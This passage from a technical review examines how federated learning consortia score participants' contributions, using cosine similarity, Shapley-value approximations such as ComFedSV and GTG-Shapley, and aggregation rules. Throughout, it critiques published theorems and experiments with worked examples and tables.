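Suppose A and B both send the update (1, 0), C sends (0, 1), and all three have equal weights. The total points in the direction (2, 1). A and B each have a utility of 0.894 alone, and C has 0.447. A and B together still have 0.894, because adding two identical updates doesn't change their direction. Adding C to either A or B gives 0.949, and the full group has 1.

A adds 0.894 to the empty coalition, an average of 0.251 to the one-member coalitions and 0.051 to the coalition of B and C. A's Shapley value is the mean of these three numbers, 0.399, so A and B each get 39.9% of the total and C gets 20.2%. The shortcut gives cosines of 0.894, 0.894 and 0.447, which rescale to 40%, 40% and 20%, very close to the Shapley shares in this case.

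However, the full group's utility is always 1, because the total update is being compared with itself. A round that ruins the model therefore has the same full-group utility as one that greatly improves it. The scores satisfy the Shapley axioms, but they divide agreement with the total update. A consortium that wants to divide a gain in accuracy needs some reason to think that participants who score higher on agreement also contribute more to accuracy.

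### What the error theorem guarantees

Xu and colleagues prove a bound on the error of the shortcut. The theorem assumes that every rescaled update has length $\Gamma$ and that for some positive number $I$, every participant satisfies $|u_i \cdot u_N| \ge 1/I$. Then

$$\phi_i - L_i \psi_i \le I\,\Gamma^2,$$

where $\phi_i$ is the exact cosine gradient Shapley value and $L_i$ is a scaling factor. They say that rescaling the scores removes this factor. That works only if it is about the same for everyone, as it is in the example, where it is 0.68 for A and B and 0.72 for C.

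The bound is much weaker than it looks. Xu and colleagues note that it shrinks with the square of $\Gamma$, although the second condition limits how small $\Gamma$ can be. But cosines don't depend on length, so changing $\Gamma$ doesn't change the actual error. If no weight is negative, $u_N$ is at most $\Gamma$ long, so $|u_i \cdot u_N|$ is at most $\Gamma^2$. The second condition then requires $I$ to be at least $1/\Gamma^2$, so the bound is never below 1, which is the sum of all the participants' scores. In the example, the bound is 3 whatever the value of $\Gamma$.

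The second condition also excludes any participant whose update is at right angles to the total. Xu and colleagues take such an update to be low quality, but it could also come from unusual data. *Towards Fair Graph Federated Learning via Incentive Mechanisms* (Pan, Xu and colleagues, 2023) restates the theorem with the inequality in this condition reversed. This must be a mistake, since it would exclude the participants who agree most with the group.

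Xu and colleagues also compared the shortcut with permutation sampling on random vectors, and the shortcut was faster and more accurate. This test was very easy because independent random vectors with many entries are nearly perpendicular. Their exact scores are therefore almost equal, so a method that gave every vector the same score would also have done well.

### Better and worse gradients as rewards

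Xu and colleagues don't pay participants in money, because nobody has an agreed exchange rate between money and updates. Instead, participants with higher scores receive more of the group's update. After each round, the server updates a running average of each participant's cosine score, with 95% of the weight on the previous average in their experiments, and rescales the averages to sum to 1. These are the weights $r_i$ for the next round. The server then sends participant $i$ only a fraction

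$$\frac{\tanh(\beta r_i)}{\max_j \tanh(\beta r_j)}$$

of the entries in the total update, keeping the largest and setting the rest to zero. A higher $\beta$ makes the rewards more equal, and as $\beta$ approaches infinity everyone gets the full update, as in ordinary federated learning.

One illustration used five participants with 600 handwritten digits each. Two had correct labels, and their scores averaged 0.33 and 0.34. The other three had 20%, 40% and 60% wrong labels, and their scores averaged 0.19, 0.09 and 0.04. The participant with the most wrong labels lost 83% of the entries in the updates it received, while the two with correct labels lost less than 4%.

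The scheme works less well for C in the two-dimensional example. If the weights are 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 and $\beta$ is 1, C receives 52% of the entries, which rounds down to one of the two. C gets the larger entry, which A and B's data determine, so its copy of the model would learn nothing from its own data. C's low score also reduces its weight in the next round, which turns the total further away from C's update. If the updates kept pointing in the same directions, C's weight would eventually fall to zero. Lin, Xu and colleagues later described a similar "rich get richer" effect in existing fairness schemes and warned that it discourages participants with fewer resources.

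Xu and colleagues measured fairness by the correlation between participants' standalone accuracy and the accuracy of their final models. With their method, the correlation was above 0.8 in every setting of the main experiments, while with FedAvg it was as low as −0.46. But standalone accuracy is a poor measure of what a participant adds to a group. When the participants had different numbers of classes, one of them had all ten, so the participant with a single class had no class that the others lacked. The experiment therefore could not show how the method treats a participant with rare data.

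### Scoring class by class

Tastan and colleagues' method, ShapFed, scores participants using only the last layer of the network. In a classifier, this layer has one column of parameters for each class. The server computes the cosine between each column of a participant's update and the same column of the group's update, which gives one cosine per class. It rescales these cosines, averages them over the classes and smooths the results over the rounds. These scores determine each participant's weight in the average and how much of the shared model the participant receives. The server never evaluates a coalition, and the only theoretical link to the Shapley value is Xu and colleagues' error theorem.

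Tastan and colleagues argue that comparing whole networks becomes unreliable when the networks are large. They tested this on chest X-rays from two classes, using five participants with datasets of equal size. The first participant had 40% of one class and none of the other, the fifth had the reverse, and the third had 20% of each. Shapley values based on validation accuracy ranked the third participant highest and the first and fifth lowest, and so did ShapFed. The whole-network cosine gave the fourth participant far too high a score, although its data had the same proportions as the second's with the classes swapped.

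In another test, four participants trained on small photographs, and one of them held 70% of the data. That participant reached an accuracy of 75.8% alone, 81.4% with ShapFed, and only 57.2% with the method of Xu and colleagues. With their method, the correlation that Xu and colleagues use to measure fairness was −0.98, in sharp contrast to their own results. However, the four participants' final accuracies were all between 57% and 61%, so the correlation depends on very small differences.

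The evidence that ShapFed approximates Shapley values comes mainly from comparing coloured charts for four or five participants. Tastan and colleagues leave to future work the question of why the last layer should be a good indicator. The list of class scores is probably more useful than the average. If a participant has a cosine of 1 for one class and 0 for nine others, the average before rescaling is only 0.1, but the list identifies the class the participant is helping with. A consortium that cares about a rare disease could give the class for that disease more weight.

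### Smoothing the angle over time

The server can also use cosine scores to weight each update, without any rewards. FedAdp, from Wu and Wang's *Fast-Convergent Federated Learning With Adaptive Weighting* (2021), aims to train a model in fewer rounds when data are non-IID. The server measures the angle between each participant's update and the total, then averages it over all rounds so far. According to *An Element-Wise Weights Aggregation Method for Federated Learning* (2024), the averaging reduces instability from random changes in the angle. An S-shaped function turns small average angles into high scores, and the server combines these scores with dataset sizes to get the weights.

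FedAdp needed up to 54% fewer rounds than FedAvg on handwritten digits and up to 45% fewer on clothing pictures. In *FedImp*, Tran, Ta and Tran (2026) repeated the digit experiments with ten participants to look for a case where FedAdp would fail. When three, five or seven participants had skewed data, FedAdp gave them less weight than the others and its accuracy stayed fairly stable. But when seven participants all had the same skewed data, its accuracy suddenly dropped. Those seven largely determined the direction of the total update, so their own updates seemed to agree well with it, and the server gave them nearly as much weight as the participants with balanced data. Averaging over time can't correct this, because the majority is the same in every round.

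Tran and colleagues instead give more weight to participants with a greater variety of labels, measured by entropy. Their method needed up to 67% fewer rounds than FedAdp on handwritten characters. It would not help a clinic that treats a single rare disease, since a dataset with only one label has an entropy of zero. The server also has to trust what participants report about their labels. The more recent *FedAWA* still uses cosine weighting, giving more weight to updates that align with the overall direction, and needs no extra data.

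### When the majority is the wrong reference

The main objection to cosine scores is that being similar to the majority isn't the same as being useful. If nine hospitals with identical data each send the update (1, 0) and a clinic with rare cases sends (0, 1), the equally weighted average is (0.9, 0.1). Each hospital's cosine similarity to that average is about 0.99, while the clinic's is about 0.11.

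| Group | Participant | Shortcut | Exact cosine gradient Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | A or B | 40% | 39.9% |
| A, B and C | C | 20% | 20.2% |
| Nine hospitals and a clinic | Each hospital | 11.0% | 11.3% |
| Nine hospitals and a clinic | The clinic | 1.2% | −1.5% |

The Shapley value divides the credit for what the nine hospitals have in common among them when the utility is accuracy, but when the utility is the cosine, the duplicates dominate the total and the clinic gets almost no credit. The clinic's exact value is even slightly negative, because adding it to a small group of hospitals turns their joint update away from the total. A participant who sent random noise would also be nearly at right angles to the total, so the server can't distinguish rare data from useless data by the cosine alone.

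Jaramillo Velez and colleagues raise two further objections. The cosine ignores the size of an update and which features it affects, so two models can look similar but behave very differently. The total may include updates from careless or hostile participants, which makes it a poor standard for judging anyone else.

Pan and colleagues found a case of this kind when they trained a model on protein structures divided equally among five participants. One participant lowered the model's performance at first but contributed the most after several rounds. They observed that such late contributors often have diverse data, and that a score based only on alignment would undervalue them. They therefore added a second term to the score, the share of all structural patterns in the federation that appear in a participant's data. Removing this term reduced their fairness measure from 0.79 to 0.72, and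 removing the cosine term reduced it to 0.74. These differences are no larger than the spread between runs, so they are weak evidence for either term.

Defenders can reply that alignment with the total update is closely related to reducing the loss. The linear approximation from the previous section gives a participant a score of $-p_i\, g \cdot u_i$, where $p_i$ is its share of the data and $g$ is the validation gradient. If each participant takes one small step, the total update $u_N$ points directly against the gradient of the loss on everyone's pooled training data. Using that gradient in place of $g$ makes the score proportional to $p_i\, u_N \cdot u_i$, which differs from the cosine score only in the weight $p_i$ and the lengths of the updates. Wu and Wang also prove a theorem connecting alignment to the fall in the global loss.

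This is a good argument, but it also means that cosine scores still use a test set, namely the participants' pooled training data. Whoever has the most weight in the total also has the most weight in the test. That is sensible if the model will serve patients in the same proportions, but wrong if the consortium invited the clinic because its patients are rare.

Defenders can also point out that a low score need not be permanent. Once the model has learned from the majority's data, its remaining errors should be on rare cases, and the total update should move closer to the updates from participants who have those cases. Xu and colleagues saw something similar in a test with three participants, where the one with the most classes scored low at first but soon overtook the others.

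Cosine scores can also become unreliable late in training. In the one-parameter model from earlier sections, the shared value settles at 6, where A's update is −1 and B's is +1. The total is zero, so the cosine is undefined. If random variation makes B's update slightly larger in magnitude, B scores 1 and A scores −1. If it makes A's slightly larger, the scores are reversed. In deep networks, updates from non-IID data can also largely cancel out near the end of training, and the direction of the remaining total may be mostly noise.

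### How well cosine scores match Shapley scores

Jaramillo Velez and colleagues also compared cosine scores with multi-round Shapley scores in their experiment with nine non-IID participants. They summed the cosine scores over all rounds and repeated the experiment ten times. The table gives Spearman's rank correlation with the multi-round scores for both the cosine scores and leave-one-out.

| Dataset | Cosine score | Leave-one-out |
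|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions | 0.002 | 0.821 |
| Brain scans | 0.083 | 0.793 |
| Tissue samples | 0.211 | 0.546 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.004 | 0.684 |

On average, the cosine ranking was hardly better than a random one. For skin lesions, the reported spread between runs was 0.667, almost twice what random rankings of nine participants would produce. The cosine scores must therefore have ranked the participants roughly correctly in some runs and roughly backwards in others, and a consortium that trains its model only once would not know which ranking it had.

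Jaramillo Velez and colleagues describe the score in this test as the similarity between a participant's update and the total update, but their formula compares whole models. Both models contain the starting model, which is usually much larger than any single round's updates, so the cosines would all be close to 1 and the ranking would depend on the lengths of the updates as well as their directions. If the software follows the formula, we can learn little from the results about the method of Xu and colleagues. Someone should repeat the test comparing updates instead of whole models. This would take very little extra computation.

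A low correlation with Shapley scores also doesn't show that cosine scores are useless, because a score can disagree with the Shapley value and still spot bad data. Anada and colleagues note that there is no generally accepted ground truth for contributions, and they use the Shapley value only as a reference. When participants have IID data, an update that disagrees with the others probably comes from wrong labels or a broken sensor, so the majority is a good standard. This was the case in the example with wrong labels, and in another experiment cosine scores tracked label noise better than GTG-Shapley did. When participants have non-IID data, an update may disagree with the others just because the participant's data are different.

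Even for spotting bad data, the evidence for cosine scores is mixed. When Jaramillo Velez and colleagues gave one of nine IID participants deliberately wrong labels, multi-round Shapley scores ranked the attacker last more often than cosine scores did. A dishonest participant can also try to imitate the direction of the majority's updates. A server could still use cosine scores as a quick check to decide whose data to ask about, but a consortium with non-IID data should not use them to divide money.

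## Would the same participant get the same score again?

If a consortium trains its model again on the same data, a fair scoring method should give every participant roughly the same score. Per-round Shapley values often fail this test. They depend on which participants the server selects, and they can change when the server combines the updates with a different rule. If the server saves time by sampling the orders in which participants could join, the scores also vary with the sample.

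### The luck of selection

The federated Shapley value gives participants zero for any round in which the server does not select them. In the digit experiments of Wang and colleagues, the server usually selected 10 of 100 participants in each of 25 rounds. Each participant would be selected 2.5 times on average and had a $0.9^{25}$, or about 7%, chance of never being selected. About seven participants would therefore score zero however good their data were, while about ten would take part five times or more.

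Two participants with identical data will usually end up with different numbers of selections. In any round, the probability that the server selects the first but not the second is

$$p = \frac{m(n-m)}{n(n-1)},$$

where $m$ is the number of participants selected out of $n$. Here $p$ is 1/11. After 25 rounds, the two have the same number of selections only 19% of the time. In nearly one case in four, they are at least three selections apart, which is more than the average participant gets in total.

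Fan, Fang and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Fairness for Data Valuation in Horizontal Federated Learning*, made this objection formal. They assume that both participants have useful data and earn about $\delta$ whenever the server selects them, with some random variation. After $T$ rounds, the probability that their totals differ by $s\delta$ or more is then at least

$$\sum_{a=s}^{T}\; \sum_{b=0}^{\lfloor (T-a)/2 \rfloor} \frac{T!}{b!\,(a+b)!\,(T-a-2b)!}\; p^{a+2b}\,(1-2p)^{T-a-2b}.$$

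In this sum, the server selects one of the two without the other $a+b$ times, and the other without the first $b$ times. The published formula has $1-p$ where it should have $1-2p$, and for the example above it gives an impossible probability of 3.5. The corrected formula gives 41% for a difference of at least $\delta$. This is a cautious bound. If there were no random variation in the scores, the true figure would be 81%.

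Two participants with the same data have equal expected scores, but Fan and colleagues object that this helps little when the consortium trains only once. They gave two of ten participants the same handwritten digits and trained for ten rounds, selecting three participants per round. In 65% of 50 repetitions, the two participants' scores differed by more than half of the higher score.

More rounds would make scores more repeatable, at least if every round counted equally. The typical gap between two participants' selection counts is 85% of the average count after 25 rounds, but only 8.5% after 2,500.

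Whether a participant should get a zero for a round it sat out depends on what the consortium pays for. Zeros make sense if it pays for work done, because the participant did nothing for the model in that round and the score measures contributions to this particular model. They don't make sense if it pays for the data each member made available, because the server leaves participants out only to save communication, and a participant may have been ready to take part in every round.

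### Filling in the missing rounds

Fan and colleagues' remedy is the completed federated Shapley value, or ComFedSV, which estimates what the unselected participants would have contributed. It uses a table called the utility matrix, with one row per round and one column per coalition. The entry $U_{t,S}$ is the amount by which the test loss would have fallen in round $t$ if the server had averaged only the updates of coalition $S$. With the complete table, the server could apply the Shapley formula to all participants in every round, selected or not.

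The server can calculate only a small fraction of these entries. With ten participants and 100 rounds, the table has 102,400 entries. If the server selects three participants in a round, it can rebuild models for their eight coalitions, but not for the other 1,016. Fan and colleagues also require at least one round in which everyone takes part, because the server can't estimate the contribution of a participant that has never taken part. With one such round and three participants in each of the others, the server can still calculate fewer than 2% of the entries.

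It can estimate the rest if the matrix has approximately low rank, meaning that a short list of numbers for each round and another for each coalition are enough to reproduce every entry closely. We can expect this because participants with similar data produce similar columns, and the global model changes only a little between rounds, which makes consecutive rows similar. If the utilities barely change over 20 rounds, for example, one row approximates all 20.

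Fan and colleagues prove that, for convex, smooth losses whose slope is bounded, the number of distinct rows needed for accuracy $\epsilon$ is at most proportional to the total distance the global model travels, divided by $\epsilon$. If the loss is also strongly convex and the steps shrink suitably, the rank grows only with $\log T/\epsilon$ and doesn't depend on the number of participants. Neural networks don't satisfy these conditions, so Fan and colleagues calculated complete matrices for two small networks and a logistic regression. In all three, a few components accounted for most of the matrix.

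To fill in the table, the server looks for a vector $a_t$ for each round and a vector $b_S$ for each coalition that minimise

$$\sum_{\text{known } (t,S)} \big(U_{t,S} - a_t \cdot b_S\big)^2 + \lambda \Big( \sum_t \lVert a_t \rVert^2 + \sum_S \lVert b_S \rVert^2 \Big).$$

The first part favors a close fit to the known entries, and the second keeps the vectors small to prevent overfitting. Recommender systems use the same technique to predict how a viewer would rate a film they haven't seen. The server then uses $a_t \cdot b_S$ as the utility of coalition $S$ in round $t$, applies the Shapley formula and adds up the results across rounds. For larger groups, it samples joining orders and completes only the columns needed for those orders.

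If the server normally selects three of ten participants, it observes coalitions of four or more only in the round where everyone takes part, so 848 of the 1,024 columns have just one known entry each. For each of these coalitions, the minimisation makes $b_S$ a multiple of the vector for that round, so their relative utilities stay the same throughout training. Joining coalitions of four to nine others makes up six tenths of a participant's Shapley value, and ComFedSV extrapolates that part from one round. If it is the first round, a participant whose data become useful later will probably score too low. The server could reduce this problem by scheduling several full rounds at different stages of training, each of which needs about as much communication as three or four ordinary rounds.

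The fairness theorem depends on how accurately the server fills in the table. Suppose that for every coalition, the absolute errors add up to at most $\delta$ over all rounds. Fan and colleagues conclude that two participants who add the same utility to every coalition have scores within $4\delta/n$ of each other. But the last step of their proof drops a sum over coalitions that equals $n$, so the proof supports only a bound of $4\delta$. For ten participants, this guarantee is ten times weaker than the published one. It still implies equal scores for identical data if the table is filled in perfectly, but a server can't check whether it is, because it doesn't know the true values of the missing entries.

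ComFedSV did better in experiments than the theory might suggest. When two of the ten participants were identical, it gave them more similar scores than the federated Shapley value did on all four datasets. In another test, Fan and colleagues added noise to between 0% and 45% of each participant's data. ComFedSV ranked the participants by noise more accurately than the federated Shapley value, and almost as well as scores calculated from the full matrix. In a test with 100 participants, ten of whom had 30% wrong labels, ComFedSV was better than the federated Shapley value at finding those ten in most settings.

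The full-matrix scores used for comparison are still per-round scores from stored updates, so these tests don't show that ComFedSV comes closer to retrained Shapley values. ComFedSV also takes longer to compute than the federated Shapley value, roughly three times as long when the server selects 30% of the participants. ComFedSV's scores add up to the improvement the model would have made if everyone had taken part in every round, so a consortium has to rescale them before dividing the actual gain.

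### Why early rounds pay more

A participant's score also depends on when the server selects them, because the model improves fastest at the beginning. If accuracy rises by 50 points in round 1 and by 0.1 points in round 20, someone selected only in round 1 would on average get a score 500 times as high as someone with identical data selected only in round 20.

Wang and colleagues reduce this effect by dividing each round's scores by the length of the vector they form, which made noisy and backdoored participants easier to find. The rescaling probably helps because almost any update improves an untrained model, so scores from the early rounds, which dominate the ordinary totals, are a poor measure of data quality.

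The normalised scores no longer add up to the model's improvement, because a round that gains 50 points counts no more than one that gains a tenth of a point. They also violate additivity. Suppose that in one round, two participants score 3 and 0 on one half of the test set, and 0 and 4 on the other half. Normalising each half's scores and then adding them gives each participant 1. But if the server adds the scores first, it gets 3 and 4, which normalise to 0.6 and 0.8. The participants' relative pay would then depend on whether the server had split the test set.

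Normalisation also amplifies noise. Once the model has stopped improving, most of the differences between coalitions may be measurement error, and dividing by a small number gives this error as much weight as the real gains of the first round.

### Changing the aggregation rule

Even if everyone takes part in every round, scores can depend on how the server combines the updates. In *On the Volatility of Shapley-Based Contribution Metrics in Federated Learning*, Geimer, Fiz and State (2024) compared eight aggregation rules in more than 20,000 training runs. Besides FedAvg, they tested four rules that use momentum or adaptive step sizes to speed up training, and three that limit the influence of unusual updates, such as Krum, which discards updates that lie far from the others.

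In experiments by Geimer and colleagues, three participants trained on each of two sets of small photographs, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and five trained on each of two simpler sets, one of handwritten digits and one of clothing pictures. The researchers varied how unequal the participants' datasets were in size but kept the mix of classes similar. They used stored updates to calculate Shapley values for each round, then converted the totals to percentages.

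In some runs with three participants, changing the aggregation rule moved a participant's share by 50 percentage points. FedAvg's scores matched those of the other rules more often than most, but still sometimes differed by 30 points. Making the datasets more equal did not reduce these differences. A company that expects half the profit could therefore get almost nothing because of the choice of aggregation rule, which has little to do with its data.

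Geimer and colleagues argue that the scores should not change if the data, model and training objective stay the same, so two aggregation rules that lead to equally good models should also lead to the same payments. This is reasonable, but the Shapley axioms don't imply it, because a different rule produces different coalition models and therefore a different utility function. If the Krum rule discards a participant's update, for example, that participant contributed nothing to the model in that round. The scores therefore vary partly because they measure something different under each rule, and a consortium should agree on the rule before anyone can calculate which one pays them best.

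Part of the disagreement may also come from the scoring procedure. Geimer and colleagues gave later rounds less weight and ignored all rounds after a cut-off. For each rule, they set the cut-off to the average of the values that had brought the scores closest to the participants' shares of the data. Two rules could therefore disagree because their scores covered different parts of the training run.

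They also used dataset size as the ground truth for accuracy, which is more defensible here than usual because the participants were honest and had similar mixes of classes. The table shows the average squared distance from the size-based shares on CIFAR-10, multiplied by 100, when participants made two passes through their data each round.

| Method | Very unequal sizes | Slightly unequal sizes | Nearly equal sizes |
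|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley scores with FedAvg | 3.71 | 0.86 | 0.77 |
| Shapley scores with Krum | 22.71 | 7.14 | 2.30 |
| Equal pay for everyone | 16.67 | 2.15 | 0.22 |

The last row gives the expected error of equal pay, $(n-1)/(n^2\alpha+n)$, where a larger $\alpha$ means more equal datasets. More studies should include this baseline. With FedAvg, the scores are much better than equal pay when sizes differ a lot, but worse when sizes are nearly equal. With Krum, they are worse than equal pay in all three cases. Averages also hide large individual errors. With FedAvg and very unequal sizes, the participant with the largest error was off by about 13 percentage points on average.

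### Averaging over many rules

*FedRandom*, by the same team, treats the disagreement between rules as noise around a true contribution and tries to average it out. In every round, the server picks one of five aggregation rules at random. It repeats the whole training process, 30 times in the experiments, and averages each participant's percentage share over the repetitions. Each repetition uses a different sequence of rules, so the server can generate as many samples as it has time for.

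A participant's share typically varied by 0.3 to 1.7 percentage points between runs, compared with about five points between the eight separate rules in several settings. If the 30 runs also started from different random models, this is good news for repeatability, because random variation in training matters much less than the choice of rule. The real variation between runs would be larger if they all started from the same model.

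However, some of the reduction in spread comes from leaving out Krum, which had by far the worst scores in the earlier study. The eight separate rules include Krum, while *FedRandom* uses only five of the best rules.

*FedRandom* also came closer to the size-based shares than the average of the eight rules did in 275 of 324 scenarios. According to the abstract, the improvement was more than a third in half of the scenarios, but the detailed results don't support this. Only three of the 36 combinations of dataset, size distribution and training length show an improvement of more than a third, and the median improvement is about 11%.

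More seriously, the averages can be consistent but far from the ground truth. On CIFAR-10 with three participants and nearly equal datasets, the participant with the largest error was off by about 27 percentage points, both with *FedRandom* and with the average of the eight rules. An error that large might give a participant 60% of the money for a third of the data. Geimer and colleagues reported only six to seven points for FedAvg in what should be the same setting. Their tuned cut-offs may explain some of the difference. Paying every participant equally would have come closer to the size-based shares than *FedRandom* did in all the settings with nearly equal datasets.

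Averaging removes random error, but it can't remove an error that all the samples share. The consortium will use a model trained with only one of the five rules, so the average over all five need not measure contributions to that model.

The method also takes a lot of computing time. Thirty extra training runs are enough to calculate retrained Shapley values for five participants, and three participants need only six. Retrained values would also vary somewhat between runs, but they would measure what each coalition can achieve without the other participants. For groups of this size, retraining seems a better use of the same computing time.

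### Can the scores detect bad labels?

*On the Fragility of Contribution Evaluation in Federated Learning* (Pejo, Biczok and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments that are especially informative because every setting was repeated ten times. Five participants trained a small network on CIFAR-10, and the server scored them using two methods, GTG-Shapley and the smoothed cosine score from FedAdp. Pejo and colleagues corrected for negative scores and rescaled the results to add up to 1, so an equal share is 0.2.

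The study compared five aggregation rules: ordinary FedAvg, FedProx, FedNova, Krum and Zeno. FedProx discourages participants from moving far from the global model during local training, and FedNova corrects for differences in how much local training participants do. Krum, in the version used here, keeps only the update closest to its neighbours. Zeno tests each update on trusted data and discards the worst ones.

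In the clearest test, Pejo and colleagues gave all participants IID data but randomly reassigned 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of their labels. A score that measures data quality should fall from left to right in this table.

| Rule | Score | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | GTG-Shapley | 0.203 | 0.193 | 0.197 | 0.218 | 0.189 |
| FedAvg | Cosine | 0.215 | 0.213 | 0.206 | 0.193 | 0.173 |
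| FedProx | GTG-Shapley | 0.182 | 0.200 | 0.191 | 0.226 | 0.201 |
| FedProx | Cosine | 0.215 | 0.214 | 0.206 | 0.192 | 0.172 |
| FedNova | GTG-Shapley | 0.215 | 0.214 | 0.190 | 0.180 | 0.200 |
| FedNova | Cosine | 0.215 | 0.213 | 0.206 | 0.193 | 0.173 |
| Krum | GTG-Shapley | 0.194 | 0.195 | 0.201 | 0.208 | 0.203 |
| Krum | Cosine | 0.188 | 0.190 | 0.192 | 0.219 | 0.212 |
| Zeno | GTG-Shapley | 0.187 | 0.227 | 0.198 | 0.201 | 0.187 |
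| Zeno | Cosine | 0.211 | 0.217 | 0.212 | 0.190 | 0.170 |

With FedAvg, the cosine scores fell steadily as the noise increased, while GTG-Shapley gave the highest score to the participant with 75% noise. The cosine scores also hardly changed between repetitions, with a spread of at most 0.001. For GTG-Shapley, the spread was 0.031 for the participant with clean labels and 0.025 for the one with random labels, and their average scores differed by only 0.014. GTG-Shapley scores from a single run are therefore too unreliable for a consortium to use in dividing money. If the errors are roughly normal, the clean participant would score lower than the random one in over a third of single runs.

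Even the cosine scores, though consistent, only weakly separate participants with good labels from those with bad ones. A participant whose labels are pure noise still gets 17.3% of the total, compared with 21.5% for one with perfect labels. The ranking is right, but paying participants in proportion to these scores would overpay the noisy one.

With Krum, the cosine scores trend in the wrong direction. Pejo and colleagues suspect that Krum has difficulty selecting the least bad update when nearly everyone has bad labels. The scoring method probably makes this worse, because Krum uses one participant's update as the total, and that update then matches the total perfectly. If Krum often selected one of the two noisiest participants, the scores would look much like those in the table.

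In a second test, four participants were honest and the fifth either trained on wrong labels or sent reversed updates. The cosine score ranked the fifth participant last under every rule. With FedAvg, this participant's share under the cosine score was 18.8% for wrong labels and 14.5% for reversed updates, compared with 19.2% and 18.4% under GTG-Shapley. With wrong labels, the GTG-Shapley share rose to 19.8% under Krum and 21.0% under Zeno. Pejo and colleagues explain that these rules dampen the harmful update, so it does little damage when it joins a coalition. That makes sense, but the spread between runs was about four percentage points, too large to confirm such small increases.

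The result for reversed updates is suspicious. When the other participants have good IID data, adding a reversed update should increase the loss of almost any coalition, so its exact per-round Shapley value should be clearly negative. A share close to 20% suggests that the settings or the conversion to shares lost most of the information. The result also conflicts with the finding by Jaramillo Velez and colleagues that multi-round Shapley scores ranked a participant with wrong labels last more often than cosine scores did. With five participants, the server can calculate the exact values by testing only 32 rebuilt models per round, so it would be easy to check whether GTG-Shapley's approximation was at fault.

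The last test gave participants non-IID data and very different amounts of it.

| Participant | Share of the data | Cosine score | GTG-Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18.5% | 17.0% | 20.1% |
| 2 | 51.1% | 55.6% | 18.7% |
| 3 | 14.0% | 12.8% | 19.5% |
| 4 | 6.1% | 5.4% | 19.8% |
| 5 | 10.3% | 9.1% | 21.9% |

These results are for FedAvg. Pejo and colleagues conclude that the cosine score measures quantity and GTG-Shapley measures quality. By that interpretation, participant 4's few examples might be worth as much as participant 2's many. But GTG-Shapley also gave nearly equal shares to participants with perfect labels and participants with random labels, so its equal shares here are weak evidence of equal quality. FedAdp's aggregation weights include dataset size, so if the software used those weights as scores, the scores matched the data shares by design.

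The study presents both kinds of scores as sensitive to the aggregation rule, but the evidence is uneven. In the test with very different amounts of data, Pejo and colleagues report a root-mean-square difference of 0.17 between the cosine scores under FedAvg and those under FedProx or FedNova. Yet the average scores they list for the three rules differ by at most 0.001. A difference of 0.001 can be statistically significant when scores hardly vary between runs, but it wouldn't affect anyone's payment. Krum does make a real difference, because it reverses the noise ranking. For GTG-Shapley, most differences between rules are no larger than those between repetitions. Pejo and colleagues also tuned the learning rate, its decay and momentum separately for each rule, so some of the remaining differences may come from local training.

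Five participants is a realistic number for a consortium of companies, and Pejo and colleagues chose it partly because most scores shrink towards zero in larger groups. Ten repetitions are enough to show that these GTG-Shapley scores were too noisy to use. But all the tests used one dataset and one small network, so we can't tell from them how often scores would be this noisy with other data or networks. A consortium could learn more by repeating its own training a few times and checking whether the scores differ more between participants than between runs.

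### How much sampling error can fairness tolerate?

Sampling also makes scores vary by chance. Exact Shapley values give identical participants identical scores, but estimates usually don't, because the participants appear at different places in the sampled joining orders. *Probably Approximate Shapley Fairness with Applications in Machine Learning* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2022) therefore relaxes the axioms. Let $\phi_i$ be participant $i$'s exact value and $\hat\phi_i$ its estimate. The tolerance for participant $i$ is $\varepsilon_1|\phi_i| + \varepsilon_2$, a relative error plus a small absolute one. Estimates are approximately fair if they meet three conditions.

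- If a participant's exact value is zero, its estimate is within $\varepsilon_2$ of zero.
- If two participants have equal exact values, their estimates differ by no more than the sum of their tolerances.
- If one participant adds more than another to every coalition, its estimate may be lower than the other's only by less than the sum of their tolerances.

The estimates are "probably" approximately fair if all three conditions hold simultaneously with probability at least $1-\delta$. Zhou and colleagues leave out efficiency because they consider it unsuitable for machine learning, although it matters to a consortium with a fixed sum to divide.

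Their guarantee depends on a signal-to-noise ratio that they call the fidelity score,

$$f_i = \frac{\big(|\phi_i| + \varepsilon_2/\varepsilon_1\big)^2}{\operatorname{Var}(\hat\phi_i)}.$$

Chebyshev's inequality limits how often a random quantity falls far from its mean. It implies that the probability of unfairness is at most $n/(\varepsilon_1^2 f_{\min})$, where $f_{\min}$ is the lowest fidelity score in the group. Because the conditions compare participants with one another, one badly estimated participant can spoil the guarantee for everyone.

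Suppose ten participants each have an exact value of eight points, and the consortium accepts a relative error of 10%, with a negligible $\varepsilon_2$. The scores of two identical participants could then differ by up to 1.6 points. To guarantee the 10% limit with 95% probability, the lowest fidelity score must be at least 20,000. If the credit from a single joining order has a standard deviation of ten points, that takes 31,250 orders. With a 25% limit, the scores could differ by up to four points, and 5,000 orders suffice. These figures rely on Chebyshev's inequality, which is very conservative. If the errors were normally distributed, about 1,200 orders would be enough for the 10% limit. As with Hoeffding's bound, calculating the exact values would take hardly any more work than sampling.

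For larger groups, the necessary number of samples grows in proportion to $n^2$, whether or not the estimates are independent. Zhou and colleagues describe it as growing in proportion to $n$ if the estimates are independent, and to $n^2$ otherwise. But their bound for independent estimates is proportional to $n/\big(1-(1-\delta)^{1/n}\big)$, and the denominator shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/n$.

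Their sampling method, greedy active estimation, is designed to raise the lowest fidelity score. After an initial round of ordinary sampling, it takes each further sample for the participant with the lowest current score. It also estimates which coalition sizes matter most for that participant's estimate, samples those more often, and corrects the average for the uneven sampling. In a test with 50 data points and an exact copy of each, it gave clearly different estimates to a smaller share of the identical pairs than several older methods did.

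They also applied their method to the federated Shapley value with ten participants who held images of handwritten digits. The table compares ordinary sampling with one version of the method. A pair is misordered if the estimates rank its two participants differently from the reference values. They counted each pair twice, so the maximum is 90, and random rankings would average 45.

| Data | Average error: ordinary | Average error: greedy active | Misordered: ordinary | Misordered: greedy active |
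|---|---|---|---|---|
| IID, equal sizes | 13% | 6% | 41.6 | 46.4 |
| Similar data, very different sizes | 13% | 6% | 38.4 | 46.0 |
| Different numbers of digits | 13% | 6% | 13.6 | 5.2 |

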